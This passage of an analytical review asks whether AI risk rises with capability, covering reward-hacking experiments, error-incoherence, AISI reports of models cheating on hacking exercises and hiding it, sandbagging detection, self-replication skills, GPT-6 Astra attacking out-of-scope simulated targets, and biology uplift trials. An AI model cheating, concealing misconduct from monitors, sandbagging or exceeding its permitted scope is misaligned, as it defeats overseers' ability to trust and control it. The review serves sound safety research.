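Good safeguards may also be rarer than Casper's description suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. If safeguards are usually this weak, some of the most capable models belong in the poorly safeguarded group, and the distinction between them and open-weight models matters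 less.

Capability still limits what any model can contribute. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* treats capability as the upper limit on the help a model could give a terrorist, with safeguards and the model's disposition determining how much it does give. Removing a model's refusals doesn't add knowledge it lacks, such as chemistry. Casper also expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which would be a temporary shock to cybersecurity. Progress at the frontier therefore affects when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, even if attackers never use the leading model.

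### More than one kind of ability

A more basic objection is that different failures depend on different abilities, so ranking models on a single scale of intelligence can be misleading. The objections so far mostly treat capability as one quantity and add other factors. Sienicki and Sienicki ask which combinations of technical ability, human use, dependence on AI and weak safeguards could let harm spread too far for society to interrupt. They argue that a single "rogue AI" can't represent all the ways this might happen, and they list persistence and autonomy separately from capability in their equations.

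Persistence shows why this matters. AISI's simulated network attack had 32 steps. Imagine a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and gives up as soon as one fails. It completes the attack about 3% of the time, because

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$$

A more accurate model that succeeds at 99% of steps completes the attack about 72% of the time. The first model, which fails 10% of steps, could do equally well by retrying each failed step once. If the attempts are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. Retrying once therefore helps as much here as a tenfold cut in the error rate, but a test of single steps would miss the improvement.

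Other failures need little persistence or autonomy. A model can give dangerous medical advice in a single reply, without using tools or planning. Limiting how long a model can work unattended would make the 32-step attack harder but do almost nothing to prevent the bad advice.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats raw capability as one factor alongside accessibility, adaptability and social context. It suggests mapping the factors as a network to find where an intervention would help defenders most. It calls for future research to develop measurable indicators for them, so for now the list is more useful as a checklist than for predicting risk.

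The best reply is that these properties tend to improve together. Models that score higher on Epoch's index have generally also had longer time horizons on METR's tasks, so a general score can still predict persistence fairly well. Age also predicts many diseases, even though their causes differ. The reply is weaker for autonomy and access, because companies choose how much of each to give a model. One company may let a model work alone for a day, while another using the same model requires approval for every action.

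### When obedience helps the wrong person

Making an AI system more obedient can reduce the risk that it acts against its developer, but can also make it more useful to someone with harmful aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explore this tradeoff for future superhuman systems. Such a system might disempower humanity if it is misaligned, or help a small group of people do so if it is aligned. A would-be dictator would have trouble carrying out a long plan with a misaligned system, because they couldn't trust it to follow the plan.

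They don't think the tradeoff between misalignment risk and misuse risk is inevitable. Alignment always means alignment with some person or group, and the people left out are at risk. In theory, a system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave nobody out, but in practice anyone with enough access could use the same training techniques to give it different goals. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power itself without reliably helping someone else seize it.

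They think two groups of current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse:

- **Learning from feedback.** In the best-known version, people compare a model's answers and developers use their preferences to train it. In constitutional AI, a language model provides the feedback instead. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to provide dangerous information. Developers also train it to be harmless, which works in the other direction, but users regularly find ways around that training.
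- **Representation engineering.** Developers alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same technique can make it less honest or more willing to follow a harmful instruction.

Exploiting each technique requires a different level of access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, but retraining it with feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Anyone can attempt all three with an open-weight model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also worry about corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or redirect a system, because a criminal who gains control of the system could redirect it too.

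Other approaches need not raise misuse risk. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, which could stop users from tricking it. There is no apparent direct way for this to cause a misuse catastrophe, though it could make a system with badly chosen goals harder to correct. Other proposals include research on closed-ended goals with suitable limits, on systems that follow habits instead of planning, and on alignment with a much wider group of people. AI control, which limits the harm a system can do even if it is misaligned, has also been described as essential.

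The effect of a system's agency on risk is harder to judge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a less agentic superhuman system to pose less misalignment risk but more misuse risk, because a system with no goals of its own can't decide to resist a bad user. Agency wouldn't do much to prevent misuse of weaker systems. Today's agents are easy to trick, and their ability to act alone can make the misuse worse.

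Social measures are less likely to reduce one risk by increasing the other. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, making companies liable for harm and checking customers' identities could reduce either risk without obviously increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is an exception. Doing so gives more people the chance to misuse it and makes alignment harder to guarantee, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps powerful AI from being concentrated in a few hands.

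Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they cover only a few techniques. Their comparison with an unaligned system also has limited practical use. Few customers would pay for a system that ignored them, so companies have reason to make models obedient whether or not they worry about takeover. It would be more useful to compare obedient models that have strong protections against misuse with obedient models that have weak ones.

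The tradeoff also makes capability harder to measure. A model that misunderstands or ignores its instructions will fail many benchmark tasks, however much it knows. Some measured gains in capability may therefore reflect models following instructions more reliably, which could make misuse easier and one kind of misalignment less likely.

### What the objections defeat

Each of these arguments, if correct, defeats the proportional reading, which says that expected harm rises in step with capability in the world as it is. Their effects on the all-else-equal reading differ:

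- **Power and deployment** leaves it standing, because that reading already holds permissions and access fixed.
- **Marginal risk** defeats it only where existing tools already let attackers do everything the better model would.
- **Better defence** defeats it where defenders use the same improvement and gain more from it than attackers do. Time to adapt doesn't defeat it, since adapting means changing the conditions that the reading holds fixed.
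- **Fewer mistakes** defeats it for mistakes, and for total harm when mistakes cause most of the harm. It doesn't defeat it for misuse or misalignment taken separately.
- **Safeguards and access** leaves it standing for the same reason as power and deployment.
- **Different kinds of ability** defeats it as a claim about general intelligence. A narrower version can survive if it names the ability and the harm, such as skill at finding software flaws and the risk of break-ins.
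- **The alignment and misuse tradeoff** leaves it standing, because greater obedience is a change in propensity.

None of these arguments rules out the ceiling reading. Better defences can lower the worst possible harm to a particular target, but a more capable system may still be able to do more harm to targets that lack them. Risk can also rise quickly without being proportional to capability. In the 32-step attack, raising the success rate at each step by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, made the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed.

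## Experiments on misalignment in more capable models

Researchers test whether greater capability increases misalignment risk, all else being equal, by putting weaker and stronger AI systems in the same setting and comparing their behaviour. The first such experiments used flawed rewards, because theory predicts that a stronger optimiser will find more ways to score well without doing the intended task.

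### Early experiments, 2022 to 2023

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic policy, and deliberately rewarded them for slightly the wrong thing. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing neural network size or training time. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the cars' average speed. Larger agents learned to stop cars from joining the highway, which raised the average speed while a queue built up on the ramp.

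In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once agents passed a certain capability level. A developer who had tested only agents below that level would have had little warning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a different pattern in language models, which they describe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models against the imitations. When the language model generates many answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest, the gold score follows

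$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's output from its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at d = α/β. Larger language models gained less from this optimisation but did not over-optimise more. What mattered was how hard the optimisation pushed and how good the imitation was, since larger reward models held up better.

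*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents eleven tasks, found through a public contest, on which larger language models do worse. In one, the model had to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the famous ending instead. When Wei and colleagues tried the eleven tasks on even larger models, only four still showed steady decline. On six others, performance fell up to a certain model size and then recovered. The original trends were real, but they did not reliably predict how larger models would perform.

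### Consistent and erratic errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's error comes more from doing the same wrong thing every time or from doing something different on each attempt. A competent system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, while a "hot mess" fails erratically, in ways that serve no goal. The paper compares these erratic failures to industrial accidents.

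They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from scatter, added up over all the questions i in a set:

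$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means all of the error is consistent, and a value of 1 means none of it is. Because the value is a share, it can rise while both kinds of error fall, as in this invented example.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.04 |
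| Error-incoherence | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The newer model's consistent error is five-sixths lower than the older model's and its scatter is a quarter lower, so scatter makes up a larger share of its error. But if people gave the newer model ten times as much work, its total consistent error would be 0.10 on the same scale, more than the older model's 0.06. A high share of scatter therefore doesn't mean that consistent error no longer matters.

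Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. When models answered the risk questions in their own words, there was no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

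Their most robust finding was that, on every task, models' errors were more erratic on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, the researchers compared the longer half of repeated attempts at the same question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were considerably more erratic, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

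Telling a model to reason for longer did not have this effect. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, so length can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that runs long without being told to has already made a mistake in its reasoning, while a model with a larger budget has more chance to detect its mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy MMLU questions but more erratic on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In the paper's accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. That is a fair summary, but a weaker claim than the idea behind the research, that smarter systems tend to be less coherent.

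The idea came from an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherently they behaved. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The survey measured only people's impressions, and intelligent entities may seem incoherent simply because they do more things.

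### A model of an optimiser

For a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley. The height of the valley at position x is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

where b is the lowest point and A determines the valley's shape. They made the valley 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, which makes it harder to descend efficiently. During training, each model saw a position and learned to predict the algorithm's next step. Afterwards, the researchers let it run on its own predictions, so that each error affected the position from which it took the next step.

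Larger models ended closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so most of the largest models' remaining error came from variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. A supporter of the instrumental convergence argument might have expected the opposite, that a system would become a skilled optimiser while its goal was still wrong.

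The experiment is only weak evidence against that fear, because every training example pointed towards the right target. The small models missed it because they lacked skill, and nothing in the training encouraged any model to learn another goal. A closer test would train the models on data that fits two different goals, then see which one the larger models pursue when the two goals require different actions.

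They also tried averaging several answers to the same question. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias didn't change. In the invented example, averaging three answers from the newer model would cut its variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.50. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file usually can't average three attempts.

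### What error-incoherence leaves out

The name "incoherence" suggests an agent that can't stick to a plan, but critics have objected that the measure provides little information about whether a model can. A broken model that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that almost never fails could score close to 1 if its few errors were scattered, and still be very good at pursuing a long plan, including a harmful one. A scheming model that behaved perfectly whenever researchers tested it would produce no errors to classify.

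The measure for coding tasks also has a link with success built into it. Suppose a model's code passes a certain software test with probability p. Its error is then 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p), so

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

A model that improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 60% goes from 0.2 to 0.6, whatever its goals are. The link is weaker across many tests of different difficulty, but comparisons between weak and strong models on coding tasks still need to account for it. The link doesn't easily explain the result for longer and shorter attempts, since those had similar scores.

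In the paper's defence, a model with strong general skills and a settled wrong goal would usually know which action served that goal best and would take it each time, so its failures would be consistent. Finding mostly erratic failures is therefore some evidence that the models tested are not like this. The evidence is limited because a model gains little from answering a science question wrongly, so even one with a bad goal might have no reason to fail there on purpose.

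A second criticism is that longer attempts may vary more than shorter ones because of the questions themselves. For some questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support four. Long attempts at those questions would give more varied answers whichever model made them, and even a careful human might show the same pattern. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its overall difficulty but not for this difference. The correlation between length and variation would still help predict failures, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes models less stable.

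The third criticism is that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. An agent might delete a folder its user needed because it lost track of an instruction about the folder from hours earlier, because nobody had mentioned the folder and it didn't check, or because it had all the relevant information and gave the user's files too little weight. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then by giving the agent an easy way to ask. Failures that persisted after both changes would be better evidence of misalignment.

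### When the goal itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues concede a more important limit themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

A model's average behaviour can differ from the objective it was trained on, and that objective can differ from the one the developers intended. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the target was a correct answer or working code. They worry that in settings with badly specified objectives, it would become the main source of error as the others shrink.

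Their main result could then reverse. Suppose a flawed objective contributes a fixed 0.04 to a model's error and scatter contributes 0.16, for a total error of 0.20 and an error-incoherence of 0.80. If a stronger model cuts the scatter to 0.01, total error falls to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.20, but most of the remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents are an example of this failure.

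The paper therefore concludes that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important. It gives some reason to worry less about models inventing their own goals, at least in models from mid-2025, but no reason to worry less about models doing exactly what their training rewarded.

### Separating behaviour from skill

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether good behaviour rises automatically with capability, in which case testing it separately would add little. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. They combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks, including tests of ethical judgement and truthfulness, largely tracked general capability, so a developer could present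 an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, however, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, July 2026) separated capability from one kind of behaviour more carefully. (A POMDP is a mathematical description of making decisions when some relevant facts are hidden.) The study tested whether 14 models could work out what a user wanted from a vague request. In a typical case, a simulated user looking for a toy excavator says only "I need something to keep him busy". The model can ask questions before it commits to a task. The study then checks how highly the model ranks the right task among 15 candidates.

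With the vaguest requests, models on average ranked the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. A blind guess would be right about 7% of the time. In a small study with more specific requests, human assistants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. The humans did better because they asked better questions. When models read the humans' conversations instead of their own, the models' median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%.

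Dai and colleagues then compared these results with how well each model performed when it had full instructions.

| Share of the variation between models | Professional work | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by capability | 43% | 50% |
| Explained by a component independent of capability | 39% | 39% |
| Unexplained | 18% | 11% |

The independent component means that some models were consistently better or worse at understanding users than their skill would predict. Models that did well in one area also tended to do well in the others. The statistical evidence for this component is stronger for coding than for professional work, and the sample is small, with 14 models from a handful of companies.

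All 14 models did about equally well on the shopping task when they had full instructions, scoring between 81% and 88%. But when the request was vague, their scores for how highly they ranked the right product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, ranked the right task higher than the 9-billion-parameter version did. But it was also more often confidently wrong, which is harder to catch because the assistant doesn't stop to ask. This happened in 17.9% of coding cases, compared with 4.8% for the smaller model, and in 16.8% of professional cases, compared with 7.4%.

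"Task alignment" in this study means understanding a request, so most of the failures are mistakes rather than misalignment. They are relevant to the objection that better models make fewer mistakes. Capability does seem to reduce these mistakes, but it accounts for only about half of the differences between models, so smarter models might take a long time to solve the problem.

### Cheating across model generations

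The closest equivalent to Pan and colleagues' experiment in current models is AISI's July 2026 comparison of how often five models cheated on hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended solution. AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to complete its task. All five models cheated at least some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates.

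| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

In these figures, cheating does not rise with capability. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the two models behind April's jump in hacking ability, each cheated less often than their company's other models. But the differences within each company are small. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 17%, so its gap with the two later OpenAI models could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol had stood out for cheating in METR's tests, so the rate evidently depends on both the tasks and the model.

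Capability may also affect the cheating rate in two opposite ways. A stronger model finds more loopholes, but it also solves more exercises honestly, so it has fewer occasions to use them. Suppose a weak model fails to find an honest solution in 60% of runs and cheats in a fifth of those, while a strong model fails in 20% and cheats in half of those. The strong model's overall rate is slightly lower, at 10% compared with 12%, even though it cheats far more often when it can't find an honest solution. Reporting the rate separately for exercises that the model can and can't solve honestly would separate the two effects.

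Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often didn't admit cheating when testers asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI found that they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed many cases.

If Redwood Research's argument about hidden misalignment is right, concealment will become harder to detect as models improve. AISI has some evidence on this from tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It instructed models to sandbag and tried to catch them with two kinds of detector, one that reads the model's output and reasoning and one that examines its internal activity. With small models, the internal detector worked well at every level of difficulty, while the detector that read output and reasoning got worse as tasks became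 harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both became less accurate.

This roughly fits the argument, but the model and the task changed together, so the experiment can't show which made detection harder. AISI also suggests a more ordinary explanation. Models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and detectors sometimes misclassify those as deliberate failure. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for models reasoning about underperforming without being told to, and found none.

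### Self-replication

A misaligned model can do more damage if it can copy itself beyond its developer's reach. AISI uses simplified tasks to measure the skills a model would need to do this, such as renting computing power and passing the identity checks that financial companies run on customers. The earlier figures, a rise from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, cover 11 of these tasks.

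These figures measure only ability, because the testers gave the models the task. AISI considers the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in a row undetected. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four stages and couldn't retry, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real chance would probably be lower, because the models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

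The figures also need updating, since the newest models in that comparison are more than a year old. Models have become considerably better at hacking since then, and some of the same skills would help a model get past security on the machines it was trying to use. This is a reason to repeat the tests, but it doesn't show how newer models would perform on them.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The clearest recent rise in harmful behaviour between model generations appeared in a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, whose results AISI published on 28 September 2026. AISI placed OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they attacked software outside its scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in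 29.2%. The test involved no live systems, and the testers had switched off the filters designed to block this kind of activity.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions don't explain all of the behaviour. Astra was more cautious than the two older models in that it often asked for permission first, which they never did. But it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

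The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't by itself show that Astra was more willing to exceed its instructions. The chance of a completed attack is

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempted})$$

If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, Sol would have had to succeed in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97% to produce the published figures. A gap that large is possible. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

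However, AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models, including creating fake identities and posting misleading comments. These take less skill than a completed attack, so the increase probably reflects a change in propensity as well as ability. The distinction matters less for expected harm, because a company whose agent attacks a stranger's software has the same problem either way. It matters a great deal for the remedy, because developers need to change the training if propensity has grown. If only ability has grown, the earlier model had the same problem and nobody saw how serious it was.

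The models ranked in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test of whether they stay within scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI built the test using lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents had attacked a real company. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that results like these are consistent with training that removes particular bad behaviours without fixing their causes. Such training would explain why Astra does well on one test and badly on a similar one, but so would differences in the instructions and in how hard the permitted task was.

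### Changing one thing at a time

A model in a simulation may also notice signs that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently because of them. AISI names this as the main limitation of its Astra results. The model could have behaved better to pass the test, or worse because nothing real was at stake.

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, and stronger models are better at recognising tests, comparisons between models would be distorted. Suppose two models would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but never do so when they recognise a test. If the weaker model recognises 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 8% and 2%. The stronger model would seem to misbehave a quarter as often, even though the two behave equally badly in real situations. If models instead misbehaved more when they recognised a test, the stronger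 model would look worse than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, or by comparing test results with records of ordinary use.

Even when models treat every test as real, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol does not separate the effects of capability from those of training.

In its research on political persuasion, AISI gave open models of different sizes the same chat training, so that size was the main difference between them. The larger models made a higher proportion of accurate claims. This pattern did not hold among models that companies had trained with their own methods. Their accuracy varied widely, and some leading models were no more accurate than much smaller ones.

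Dai and colleagues instead kept the model's size fixed and changed its training. They used reinforcement learning to teach the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to identify what shoppers wanted. The share of cases in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%, and its success rate rose from 15% to 24%. This shows how much a company's choice of training can change a model's behaviour between releases.

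A full test of the all-else-equal reading would combine the two designs. Researchers would train models of several sizes by several methods, give every model the same tools and permissions, and count attempts at harmful actions separately from successes. Academic groups can do this with small models, as Pan and colleagues did. For the largest models, it would mean repeating training runs that few organisations other than the developers can afford.

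## Experiments on what capable models add for an attacker

To find out how much a capable model helps an attacker, researchers must measure uplift, or how much better a person does at a task with AI help than with other available means. Measuring it directly takes many volunteers and weeks of supervised work, so most of the evidence comes from less demanding tests that leave out part of what an attack would involve.

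### From written tests to the laboratory

The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment, described here from least to most realistic. In written tests, a model answers questions and researchers compare its score with an expert's. In simulated tasks, the model has to do a job on a computer, such as breaking into an imitation company network. In trials with people, researchers give some participants a model and the rest only internet access. Some of these trials involve only computer work, while others take place in a laboratory.

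Each step up adds ways to fail. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A beginner has to do that without help, then judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry out its instructions by hand. Suppose a beginner asks a good enough question 60% of the time, accepts and follows a correct answer 70% of the time, and has the manual skill to finish 50% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the beginner succeeds about 19% of the time. A perfect model would raise that to only 21%, unless it also improved the other three rates.

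Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices computer-based problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, typically did one task each. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

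However, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so testing only the models would have overstated what these people could do with AI help. A typical beginner might do even worse, because some of the participants had experience testing language models and writing prompts.

### Better answers and better protocols

AISI wrote two private tests of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models of 2022 scored well below the biologists, but models overtook them in early 2024. By 2025, models were scoring up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, or about 61% of the available marks.

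The gap was wider on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology version, and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions that came with photographs, such as a picture of bacteria in a dish. Photographs matter because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words.

AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Participants who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

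Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. The increase in successes depends on how often people succeed without AI.

| Share who succeed with the internet alone | Share who succeed at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

If 10% of people succeeded without AI, AISI's interval would put the success rate with AI between 24% and 47%. Even 24% would be a large improvement in people's ability to write a plan.

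### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit carries over to practical work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the experiment as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

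Participants received no training in the techniques. They were given five tasks, three of which made up the core of a procedure for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that developers add to block dangerous answers, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

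Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

To get more information from these small numbers, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI help raised the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

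### How both results can be true

AISI's participants had to write a good plan, while those in Hong and colleagues' study had to carry one out successfully. The models helped with step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials for another task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

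Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded any photographs, even though models had become good at interpreting them. In its laboratory studies, AISI reports that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in growing cells, although their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. A link wouldn't prove that extra use helped, because more determined people might both ask more questions and work harder.

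The laboratory result does limit how much of the writing benefit could have carried over. If the AI group's odds of finishing the core tasks had been 4.7 times the internet group's, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people instead of the four who did. That is nearly four times the internet group's rate and lies outside the interval, though a doubling of the rate lies well inside it. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few people finishing, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

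The trial's organisers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had predicted 12% and 27%. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, but adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate AI's effect outside them.

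The trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, better tools, or more skill at using AI.

The trial's models are now more than a year old. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. The models' mistakes with genetic sequences held participants back in 2025, and a newer model might make fewer of them. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so the effect of a year's progress on a novice's practical work is unknown. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about every six months. It puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9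 million for one leading set of written biology tests.

There is even less evidence on experts. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so they might gain more from the same model than novices do. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The claim that AI makes more severe biological attacks possible therefore has less laboratory support than the claim that it enables more people to carry out attacks.

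Even a large effect in a future trial would not necessarily mean an equally large rise in risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### Hacking without an expert

In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself, so a beginner's mistakes waste less of its ability. AISI therefore tests models by giving them the tasks directly. In late 2023 the best models completed under 9% of tasks suited to someone with one to three years of experience. By 2025 they completed half of such tasks, and one model had become the first to complete a task meant for someone with at least ten years' experience.

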